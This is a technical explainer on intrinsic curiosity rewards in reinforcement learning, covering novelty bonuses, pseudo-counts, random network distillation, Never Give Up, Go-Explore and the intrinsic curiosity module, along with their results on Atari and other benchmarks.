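# Artificial curiosity in reinforcement learning: what novelty and learning rewards pay for, and whether they could lead to general intelligence

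## Rewards, world models and the reason for a curiosity reward

Artificial curiosity is a reward that a reinforcement learning agent gives itself when it meets something new, surprising or learnable. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. This score usually comes from a task, such as points in a game or a signal that a robot has reached a door, and is then called an *extrinsic reward*. A curiosity reward is *intrinsic*, which means the agent computes it from its own experience or learning, regardless of the task and even without one.

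The modest case for a curiosity reward is that many tasks give out their score too rarely for an agent to learn from it. Barto (2012) made a more ambitious case in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. He pointed out that machine learning systems typically apply to single, isolated problems, and argued that an agent with a drive to build broad, reusable skills would cope better with new problems. That would move a narrow system (competent only in the domain it was built or trained for) towards general intelligence (the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of tasks not prepared for in advance). How far curiosity could move a system in that direction is a much harder question than whether it helps with a single task.

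### States, actions and return

At each time step the agent is in some *state* $s_t$, such as a position on a game board. It takes an *action* $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning consists of changing the policy. The aim is to maximise the *return*, which adds up all future rewards and gives later ones less weight:

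$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward would count.

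Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return the agent can expect from a given state. This lets later rewards influence earlier choices. Once a state reliably leads to reward, its estimated value rises, and the algorithm reinforces actions that reach it without waiting for the reward.

### Why rare rewards defeat random trial

None of this learning can start until the agent receives a reward. Suppose it must turn left or right at each of 20 junctions in a corridor, where a wrong turn ends the attempt and the only reward is a 1 at the far end. Only one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences of turns earns the reward, so an agent that turns at random has about one chance in a million per attempt. Until it first succeeds, every attempt returns zero, and a run that fails at the nineteenth junction scores the same as one that fails at the first. Every value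 estimate stays at zero, and the agent has no basis for changing its policy.

Exploration researchers use close relatives of this corridor as a standard test. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) has a similar chain and likens it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid version called "deep sea", which *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) still uses. The agent moves down an $N \times N$ grid one row at a time, stepping one cell left or right in each row, and reaches a chest in the far corner only if it goes right every time. Random movement gets there with probability $(1/2)^N$, so at $N = 50$ it would take about 1.1 quadrillion episodes (complete attempts) on average.

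The problem is actually easy. Suppose the agent moves right wherever it already knows which action does that, and tries a random action wherever it doesn't. Osband and colleagues show that this agent needs at most $N$ episodes, and $(N+1)/2$ on average. For 20 rows, that average is 10.5 episodes instead of a million, because the agent keeps track of what it hasn't tried and deliberately goes there.

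The agent also has to look more than one step ahead. Moving right in the deep-sea grid incurs a small penalty, so an agent that values only the information from its very next action stops moving right as soon as it knows what the first action does. The problem requires what Osband and colleagues call *deep exploration*, which means taking several uninformative steps to reach a place where there is something to learn. A curiosity reward can produce this behaviour because it is part of the return. If the agent expects a curiosity reward at the twelfth junction, the values of the eleven junctions before it also go up.

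### One sum, two uses

The usual recipe adds the two kinds of reward together:

$$r = r_{\text{ext}} + \beta \, r_{\text{int}}$$

*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) uses the sum in this form, with a novelty score as the intrinsic part. The number $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. If it is zero, the agent ignores curiosity, and if it is very large, the agent neglects the task. In the corridor, suppose $r_{\text{int}}$ is 1 the first time the agent reaches a junction and 0 on every later visit. A run that reaches the nineteenth junction then receives more reward than one that fails at the first, so the agent can start learning long before it reaches the end.

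Here curiosity is a bonus added to the task reward. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Latyshev and Panov (2023) describe this as introducing a bias, because the agent is now solving a slightly different problem from the one its designer set. The policy that maximises the sum of the two rewards may not maximise the task reward. The bias does less harm if the bonus fades as the agent gets to know its surroundings; otherwise, the bonus can distract the agent indefinitely.

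Intrinsic reward can also be used before there is any task. The designer drops $r_{\text{ext}}$, lets an exploration policy collect experience for intrinsic reward alone, and trains a separate policy once there is a task. This removes the bias, because the task policy never receives the intrinsic reward, but that policy's success now depends on whether the exploration gathered the experience the task needs.

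Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this with 24 intrinsic rewards. They let agents explore, then trained task policies without letting the agents collect any experience aimed at the task. On 25 simulated body-control tasks, many of the rewards led to scores as high as those of agents that had trained on the task all along. In Craftax Classic, a survival game about gathering materials and crafting tools, the best reward led to 51% of the score of agents trained on the task. So exploration without a task can be enough by itself, at least for body control, but it falls well short when success depends on combining many discoveries in the right order.

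### World models and the Dreamer design

Exploring before there is a task makes sense only if the agent keeps what it finds in a reusable form. One such form is a *world model*, which learns to predict what the agent will observe next, given what it does. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it. According to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) introduced the idea of learning behaviour inside a model to reinforcement learning, and David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber extended it in 2018 from small lookup tables to simple visual environments.

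The Dreamer family of agents grew out of this work. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third generation, DreamerV3.

1. **Encoding.** An encoder compresses the current observation $x_t$, for instance a camera image, into a small set of discrete codes $z_t$.
2. **Remembering.** A recurrent network maintains a running summary $h_t$, which it updates at every step from the previous summary, the previous codes and the last action. A single image of a maze shows only what lies straight ahead, and many places in a maze look alike, so the agent needs this memory to know where it is. Together $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the *latent state*.
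3. **Predicting.** From $h_t$ alone, before it has processed the new image, the model predicts what the codes $z_t$ will be. From the full latent state it predicts the reward and whether the episode continues, and it reconstructs the image. Training shrinks the gap between predicted and actual codes. The reconstruction is there for a reason: an encoder that turned every image into the same code would be perfectly predictable and perfectly useless.
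4. **Practising.** The policy trains on *imagined trajectories*. Starting from a latent state taken from stored experience, an *actor* network picks an action, the model predicts the next latent state and reward, and so on for 16 steps, without any contact with the real environment. A *critic* network estimates the return beyond those 16 steps. The actor then shifts towards actions that did better than the critic expected.

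All these parts train at the same time, while the actor keeps collecting real experience for the store. DreamerV3 uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 5% of its value. With the $\gamma = 0.99$ of the earlier example, it would keep 0.004%.

With one fixed configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data, and every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game did so within 100 million steps. DreamerV3 has no curiosity reward and explores by keeping its choice of actions somewhat random. The Minecraft task makes this easier by spreading its reward over a sequence of 12 items that lead up to the diamond. Similarly, if the corridor had a reward at every fifth junction, random turning would need about 32 attempts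 for each stretch, or roughly 128 in all, instead of a million. There is much less need for curiosity where a designer can supply such milestones, but exploration remains hard where nobody knows them in advance.

Hafner and colleagues also switched off different parts of the training signal to see which mattered. Dreamer's performance came mostly from reconstructing observations, and comparatively little from predicting rewards and values. A model that learns mainly from observations depends heavily on how varied they are. The world model of DreamerV4, a later version, learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, according to *Reinforcement Learning*. An intrinsic reward is a way to have the agent collect varied observations itself instead.

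### Where the intrinsic reward goes

In a design like Dreamer's, an intrinsic reward fits naturally in step 4, where the actor needs a reward for each imagined step. Keller and colleagues add a module that scores each imagined step using the recurrent summary from before and after the action. These scores train one actor and critic for exploration, while predicted task rewards train a second pair for the task. Training the module does not update the world model, which the module affects only through the experience that the exploring actor gathers.

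A step imagined by a world model has no real outcome, so a reward defined as the gap between prediction and outcome can't be computed for it. Latyshev and Panov note that such rewards need the real next state, and that one alternative is to train several models and use the spread of their predictions. Keller and colleagues first fit every scoring method to stored real experience, then apply it to imagined steps. An agent that can estimate curiosity rewards in imagination can head for a promising place without first having to reach it by chance.

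### Origins in psychology and in 1990–91

Psychologists began studying curiosity because Clark Hull's theory of motivation couldn't explain some animal behaviour. In the 1940s Hull had traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or to things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. Barto recounts findings that didn't fit this theory. Hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to do so. In 1950 Harry Harlow and two colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys spent many hours learning to unlatch a mechanical puzzle with no food or water as a reward.

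A 1957 study by William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise comes closest to the later computational work. They put rats in a figure-eight runway with striped walls, where one loop had a more complex pattern than the other. Rats that at first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the complex one, and rats rarely switched the other way. Dember and Earl proposed that an animal prefers things slightly more complex than what it is used to, and that the preferred level rises as it learns. In 1959, Robert White instead emphasized an animal's need to deal effectively with its environment. This split persists in today's division between rewards for knowledge and rewards for competence.

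Schmidhuber's first algorithm for curiosity dates from 1990 and was published as *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). A controller chooses actions, and a world model predicts their results. Schmidhuber (2010) later described the controller's intrinsic reward as proportional to the model's prediction errors. As the model improves on some part of the world, the reward there gradually disappears and the controller moves on. The design needed no new learning algorithm, because the same one that pursues a task can pursue this reward.

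In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a flaw in his earlier design. Where the environment is random, the prediction errors never go away, so the controller keeps returning to things it can never learn to predict. His revised version rewarded changes in the reliability of the predictions and added this to any external reward, much as in the sum above. He tested it in an artificial world of 100 states that was partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than with random search. This shows that directed exploration can beat undirected exploration, though only in one small world and against a weak baseline. The comparison didn't include his earlier design, so it doesn't show how much the revision contributed.

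### A room with three screens

A small example illustrates the flaw and the attempts to repair it. An agent is in a room with three screens. Each screen shows a 10-by-10 grid of black and white cells, and at every step the agent picks one screen and sees its next frame. There is no task and no extrinsic reward.

The first screen is blank. On the second, a new coin flip sets each of the 100 cells to black or white in every frame. The third repeats a sequence of 64 frames generated by a hidden rule.

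A model with no information about the screen assigns equal probability to all $2^{100}$ possible frames, so it needs 100 bits to record each one. On the blank screen, this number falls to almost zero after a few frames. On the coin-flip screen, it stays at 100 bits per frame, and the best possible guess gets 50 cells wrong on average. This error is *irreducible*, meaning that it comes from chance and learning cannot remove it. The error on the third screen is *reducible*. An agent could remove it by memorising all 64 frames, which takes 6,400 bits if it stores them cell by cell, or by finding the rule. If it finds the rule partway through the first run, it can predict the remaining frames before seeing them.

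Ideally, a curiosity reward would lead the agent to leave the blank screen almost at once and the coin flips soon after, then watch the third screen until it has learned the sequence. After that, the reward would give it no reason to stay in the room. But if the rule produces irregular-looking patterns, the second and third screens look much the same at first. The untrained model needs 100 bits to encode each frame of either one, and the agent can tell them apart only by watching longer.

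## Rewarding novel states

The simplest curiosity reward pays for *novelty*, meaning how rarely the agent has met a state, or one like it, before. If the agent can list all its states, it needs only a tally. Let $N(s)$ be the number of visits to state $s$, including the current one. The *count bonus* is then

$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1.

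The bonus uses a square root because the error of an average over $N$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent knows least about what its actions lead to. In 2008 Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman proved a limit on how far an agent with such a bonus can fall short of the best policy. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 proof by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng that a bonus no larger than $\beta/N$, which shrinks faster, can't guarantee near-optimal learning because the agent explores too little.

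Exact counts stop working when the states are images. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels, and moving an enemy by one pixel makes a different frame. The agent therefore rarely visits any state twice. Almost every frame earns the full bonus, so the bonus gives the agent little reason to seek out one frame over another.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a *density model*, which assigns a probability to every possible frame based on the frames seen so far. A new frame can get a fairly high probability if it resembles many earlier ones. They calculated a count from how much a frame's probability rises after one more viewing.

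Let $p$ be the probability of a frame before the model trains on it, and $p'$ the probability straight afterwards. Now suppose these numbers came from an ordinary tally, with $\hat{N}$ visits to this frame out of $\hat{n}$ visits in total. One more viewing would add 1 to both:

$$p = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}} \qquad p' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

The first equation gives $\hat{n} = \hat{N}/p$. Substituting this into the second and solving for $\hat{N}$ gives the *pseudo-count*:

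$$\hat{N} = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

If $p = 0.01$ and $p' = 0.02$, then $\hat{N} = 0.01 \times 0.98 / 0.01 = 0.98$ and $\hat{n} = 98$. The model behaves as if this frame had appeared about once in 98 frames, and with $\beta = 1$ the bonus is about 1. If the extra viewing had raised the probability only from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count would be about 99 and the bonus about 0.1. The second bonus is smaller, despite the same starting probability, because the model had little left to learn about the frame.

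Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with further crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. By the end, the chicken had reached the far side 1,285 times and had been at the start about 140,000 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and their ratio was wrong, but they ranked the two situations correctly, which matters most for a bonus.

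### Montezuma's Revenge

These methods became known through the game Montezuma's Revenge. The player collects keys and opens doors in a maze of trap-filled rooms, 24 of them in the first level. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent that acts at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

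Most agents published before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues added the bonus $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$ to a standard learner, where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when the pseudo-count $\hat{N}$ is zero. Within 50 million frames the agent consistently got through 15 rooms, and by 100 million frames one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points. Burda and colleagues put the average human score at 4,753.

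### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues dropped the density model and measured novelty with two neural networks. The *target* network has random weights that never change, and it turns each frame $s$ into a list of numbers $f(s)$ with no particular meaning. The *predictor* network trains on the frames the agent meets, and learns to output the same numbers. The bonus is the squared gap between the two:

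$$r_{\text{int}}(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

This works because neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues showed this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros plus a varying number of examples of a second digit, then measured its error on new images of that second digit. The error was smaller when the predictor had trained on more examples of that digit.

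The target network always gives the same output for the same frame, which distinguishes this method from rewards for failing to predict the *next* frame. Those rewards can lead to the noisy-TV problem, where an agent stays with a source of pure randomness. If the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible frame, the bonus would disappear everywhere, including in places the agent had never been. In the digit test, ordinary training didn't generalise that far.

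The bonus needed some engineering to work well:

- **Scaling.** Burda and colleagues rescaled the inputs, because a frozen target network can't adjust to them, and rescaled the bonus, because its size varies between games and over time.
- **Dying.** They let the curiosity return continue past "game over", but not the return from points. If dying ended all future curiosity reward, the agent might become too cautious to try a difficult jump. If the points return also continued, the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat.

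In 2018 this agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 1.97 billion frames, compared with 2,497 for the same learner without a bonus. It was the first to beat the average human at the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run in a longer experiment visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. One agent whose only reward was the curiosity bonus found 21 rooms.

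Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experiences them. The agent also rarely finished the level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. The novelty reward for saving a key was too small to outweigh the immediate points for using it.

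Another weakness is that nobody can predict how fast the bonus will shrink, because this depends on how the predictor learns. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the random network needs careful initialisation and that the bonus disappears as the predictor adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target outputs with samples from a normal distribution, which allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus declines.

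### Coin-flip networks

A pseudo-count has a known rate of decline, but the density model behind it must meet strict conditions. Its probabilities must add up to one, the probability of a frame must rise with every viewing, and the model must train exactly once per visit, which rules out the usual training in batches. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to estimate counts without any of this. (The name has nothing to do with the screen of coin flips in the earlier example.)

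Every time the agent visits a state, it draws a random sign $c$, either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. After $n$ visits, let $z_n$ be the average of the $n$ signs. The expected square of this average is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_n^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[c_i c_j] = \frac{n}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

The sum has $n$ terms that multiply a sign by itself, and each of these equals 1. Every other term multiplies two independent signs, so it is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ and averages zero. With two visits, for instance, the average of the signs is $+1$ or $-1$ half the time and 0 the other half, so its expected square is 1/2.

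The agent can't keep a separate list of signs for every frame, so a neural network does the averaging. It is trained to predict, from the frame alone, the sign drawn at each visit. Because the signs are random and can't be predicted, the network minimizes its squared error by outputting the average of the signs drawn for that frame, which is $z_n$. Squaring the output therefore gives an estimate of $1/n$. One sign per visit gives a very noisy estimate, so Lobel and colleagues draw $d$ signs per visit and average the $d$ squares, which divides the variance by $d$. The bonus is the square root of this average, approximately $1/\sqrt{N}$.

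The network tends to output something near zero for a frame very unlike its training data, which would wrongly imply that the frame had been seen many times. Lobel and colleagues therefore add the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that a new frame starts with a count of about one. They also train more often on rare frames, because common ones would otherwise take up most of the training.

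The researchers tested the estimate in a grid world of 42 × 42 cells, which the agent saw only as images, while they kept the true visit counts. The coin-flip network's bonus stayed close to the correct one. Pseudo-counts from PixelCNN, a neural density model first used for exploration in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. Random network distillation did better than the pseudo-counts, but its bonus was much more scattered than the coin-flip network's and fell faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$ for frequently visited states.

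Coin-flip networks have since been used outside games and robotics. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses one to estimate how often a prompt-response pair has appeared in training, and rewards the language model for rarer pairs.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

All the bonuses so far fade for good. Once a corridor has become familiar, the agent has no curiosity reason to walk down it again, even if it leads to rooms it has never entered. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, addressed this by multiplying two kinds of novelty:

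$$r_{\text{int}} = r_{\text{episode}} \times \min(\max(\alpha, 1),\, 5)$$

The first factor measures novelty within the current episode. The agent starts each episode with an empty memory and stores a short description of every state it visits. It compares the current state with the most similar ones in memory and adds up the similarities. The sum serves as a rough count of visits, and the factor is one over its square root. The second factor, $\alpha$, measures novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. It is a rescaled error from random network distillation, equal to 1 when the error is average.

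An agent can earn up to five times the episodic bonus for reaching a state that is new to the episode and highly unusual over the agent's lifetime. If it returns to the state immediately, the episodic bonus is small, so the reward is small too. In the next episode the memory is empty, and the agent is rewarded for visiting the state again. The lifetime multiplier never drops below 1, even after thousands of visits, so the agent is still rewarded the first time it walks down a familiar corridor in each episode.

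Because this bonus never disappears, it would distort the agent's play indefinitely. The agent therefore learns 32 policies in one shared network, each with its own value of $\beta$ between 0 and 0.3. The policy with $\beta = 0$ is trained only to score points, and it produced the reported scores.

The short descriptions matter as much as the formula. A network learns them by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive frames. Details that the agent can't influence don't help with this prediction, so the descriptions tend to leave them out. To test this, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built the Random Disco Maze, in which every piece of wall takes a new random colour at every step, so the agent almost never sees the same frame twice. With the learned descriptions, the agent followed each branch as far as it could before turning back. With untrained, random descriptions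 it did not explore, and neither did an agent using random network distillation. Both learned to avoid the walls, which end the episode, but had no reason to explore because stepping back and forth between two squares kept producing new frames.

In early 2020, Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, where earlier agents had scored nothing without demonstrations or hand-crafted features. It trained on 35 billion frames per game. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 10,400, no more than the same learner with a plain distillation bonus.

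*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) then made three changes. It used separate networks to estimate the value of points and the value of curiosity. A selector chose which of the 32 policies to run in each episode, based on the points each had recently earned. The network's memory was also trained on stretches of 160 steps instead of 80, which helped it connect an action with a much later reward. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. A follow-up, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), sharply reduced the number of frames needed. After 200 million frames, its agent had a higher score on Asteroids than Agent57 had after 90 billion, although it was still far behind on Alien.

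### Go-Explore

Go-Explore uses novelty without turning it into a reward. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that bonus-driven agents fail in two ways. In *detachment*, the agent uses up the bonus near a promising area, then loses track of the area and never returns. In *derailment*, the agent tries to return, but the random actions it takes to explore knock it off course.

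Their remedy is an archive of places the agent has reached, each with the sequence of actions that led there. As *Go-Explore* (2019), the first paper on the method, describes it, the agent repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a place from the archive.
2. Return to it without any random actions.
3. Explore from there, at random.
4. Add any new place to the archive, and replace a stored route if a better one turns up.

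In the Atari experiments, the agent returned by loading a saved state of the game, which takes no skill. A second phase trained a policy to follow the best routes under random disturbances. The archive groups similar frames into *cells* by shrinking each image until small differences disappear. The shrunken images need enough detail that frames don't all fall into one cell, which would stop exploration, but not so much that every frame becomes its own cell and the archive grows too large.

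Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge when it used shrunken images as cells, the groups of states it treats as the same place. Ecoffet and colleagues then defined the cells by hand, using the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held. This raised the average about fortyfold to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

In a simulated robot task, returning to saved states added a lot to counting. The robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received no reward for anything less. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves. An agent with a count bonus over exactly the same cells found none in a billion frames, 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore used for exploration. The count-bonus agent never learned to grasp reliably, and most of the cells couldn't be reached without grasping. The comparison favours Go-Explore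 in one respect, because it could load saved states, which is possible in a simulator but not with a physical robot.

### Whether the gains carried over to other games

The record scores came from different learners with very different amounts of training, so it was unclear how much the bonuses had contributed. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021), first published as a conference paper in 2020, removed these differences. It combined one learner, Rainbow, with each of four bonuses and gave every version 200 million frames. Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts, one was random network distillation, and one rewarded errors in predicting the next state. The baseline was Rainbow with *epsilon-greedy* exploration, which takes a random action some of the time.

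On Montezuma's Revenge, both kinds of pseudo-count and random network distillation averaged close to 5,000 points, far above the baseline. Random network distillation, the newer method, did no better than the pseudo-counts. But on six other games known for hard exploration, the bonuses did no better than random actions, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse. Across all 60 games, they improved some scores and lowered others by about as much.

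Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested whether tuning or the length of training could explain their result. Researchers usually tune their settings on Montezuma's Revenge, which might favour too much exploration in other games, but tuning on five easier games didn't change the overall result. Training for a billion frames on the hard games didn't change it either. They suggest that several of these games were considered hard because earlier learners were weaker, and that better learners can now handle them without special exploration.

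The earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), notes that the distillation bonus was tested without the accompanying techniques that had been critical to its original score. The study therefore measures what a bonus adds to an ordinary learner, and doesn't rule out that a system designed around the bonus could do better.

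Agent57 was such a system, and its results fit this account fairly well. A version of its underlying learner with the same kind of selector but no curiosity reward beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 games. Adding curiosity and the mechanisms for managing it raised scores above the benchmark on the other three.

Later work has found clearer benefits outside the standard Atari games. Lobel and colleagues again saw little difference between bonuses on the normal version of Montezuma's Revenge, but the coin-flip network outperformed random network distillation when they made the game randomly repeat the player's previous action more often. It also beat distillation on six of nine robot-arm tasks and on four of five other control tasks. Its lead was largest on the two hardest, where the learner without a bonus never found any reward. Novelty bonuses are still in use as of late 2026. *Going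 Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) calls coin-flip networks state of the art for pseudo-counts from images and uses jumps in novelty to pick subgoals. In Keller and colleagues' experiments, Never Give Up gave the best transfer on image-based tasks that combine several discoveries. The evidence suggests that a novelty bonus is valuable where random actions almost never reach a reward, and that elsewhere it is about as likely to hurt as to help.

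### Novelty and the three screens

The room with three screens shows what a novelty bonus does when there is no task. With exact counts and $\beta = 1$, the bonus for the blank screen falls to 0.1 by the hundredth viewing, because the frame is always the same. The coin-flip screen has $2^{100}$ possible frames, or about $10^{30}$. Even after a billion of them, the chance that any two were identical is less than one in a trillion, so every frame earns the full bonus of 1 for as long as the agent watches.

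The third screen also gives a reward of 1 per frame, but only for its first 64 frames, after which the sequence repeats. The reward per frame falls to 0.71 on the second run, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. It falls at the same rate whether the agent has found the hidden rule, memorised the frames or learned nothing. So an agent with exact counts ends up watching the coin flips and has no reason to return and learn the rule.

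The outcome changes if the agent records only how many of the 100 cells are white. On the coin-flip screen this number is nearly always between 35 and 65. After 1,000 frames the agent has seen exactly 50 white cells about 80 times, and another such frame earns a reward of only 0.11. The agent now gets little reward for watching coin flips, as it should. But it also records only the number of white cells on the third screen, which leaves out most of what the rule determines.

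Pseudo-counts can have the same effect. A simple density model might learn how often each cell is white and treat the cells as independent. After $n$ coin-flip frames, one more viewing multiplies the probability of each cell's colour by about $1 + 1/n$, and so the probability of the whole frame by about $1 + 100/n$. For such tiny probabilities, the pseudo-count formula reduces to $\hat{N} \approx 1/(p'/p - 1)$, which is $n/100$. After 10,000 frames, a frame the agent has never seen has a pseudo-count of about 100 and earns a bonus of 0.1, because the model treats all random patterns as much alike. If the frames on the third screen look equally irregular, their pseudo-counts grow at about the same rate, and the agent has no reason to prefer that screen.

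The learned descriptions in Never Give Up would probably give a similar result. The agent's only action in this room is to pick a screen, so a description needs to keep only what reveals which screen it picked. That would remove the individual coin flips, but the description would not need to keep the order of the 64 frames either. The result with random network distillation is harder to predict. The Disco Maze suggests that the coin flips would keep the agent watching for a long time, though the bonus could fade if the predictor learned to copy the target on random patterns generally.

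Whether a novelty bonus keeps the agent watching the coin flips therefore depends on which frames its representation treats as the same. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the choice of density model implicitly decides this, and they left open how to choose well. In this room, a coarser representation stops the coin flips from holding the agent there, but none of these bonuses depends on whether the agent can predict the third screen's next frame.

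## Rewarding prediction errors

A curiosity reward can also depend on what the agent fails to predict. The world model predicts the next state, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$, the agent acts and observes the actual one, $s_{t+1}$, and the reward is the squared distance between them:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

For an image, the *prediction error*, also called surprise, is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual values of each pixel. Schmidhuber's 1990 design rewarded the same quantity.

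Prediction error often accompanies novelty, because a model tends to predict badly where it has little data. But either can occur without the other. Suppose an agent has flipped a coin 10,000 times, recording heads as 1 and tails as 0. Each outcome has occurred about 5,000 times, so a count bonus with $\beta = 1$ has fallen to 0.014. The best prediction is still 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 whichever side comes up, so the agent earns a prediction-error reward of 0.25 on every flip. Now suppose the agent sees a car's odometer turn from 41,999 to 42,000. The reading is new to the agent, so the count bonus is 1. But a model that has learned how odometers count predicts the reading exactly, so the prediction-error reward is zero.

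### The intrinsic curiosity module

Raw pixels are a poor prediction target. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of every leaf correctly, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. They argue that a curiosity reward should depend only on things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else.

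Their *intrinsic curiosity module* tries to achieve this by making predictions about learned features instead of pixels:

1. An encoder network turns the current state $s_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$ into lists of numbers, the features $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$. In the experiments, a state was four small greyscale frames (7,056 pixels in total) and its features were 288 numbers.
2. An *inverse model* takes both lists and guesses which action $a_t$ the agent took between the two states. Its mistakes train the encoder as well as the inverse model itself.
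3. A *forward model* takes $\phi(s_t)$ and the action the agent really took, and predicts the next features, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$.
4. The reward is the forward model's error, with a constant $\eta$ to set its scale:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The positions of the leaves don't help the inverse model identify the action, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep them. Training also stops the encoder from giving every frame the same features, because the inverse model could then only guess the action at random. Never Give Up later trained its descriptions of states in the same way.

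This training achieves only part of what Pathak and colleagues wanted. It favours features that reveal the agent's own actions, but it doesn't directly favour features that represent a vehicle someone else is driving, even if it is about to hit the agent. The training also fails when the agent's own actions produce the randomness, because the features then have to keep some information about it.

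### Results in VizDoom and Super Mario Bros.

Pathak and colleagues first tested the module in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter game Doom. The agent had 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and its only task reward was a 1 for reaching it. When it started 270 steps away by the best route, the curious agent learned to reach the vest every time, and the same learner without curiosity never did. A version that predicted raw pixels also solved this task. From 350 steps away, the pixel version never succeeded, while the agent using the module got a perfect score in 66% of runs, which probably means two out of three, since they ran each method three times.

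To test the features, they covered 40% of the agent's view with white noise in the 270-step task. The module still got a perfect score, but the pixel version did much worse. They also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers to check whether any extra reward would have helped, and none of those agents reached the vest.

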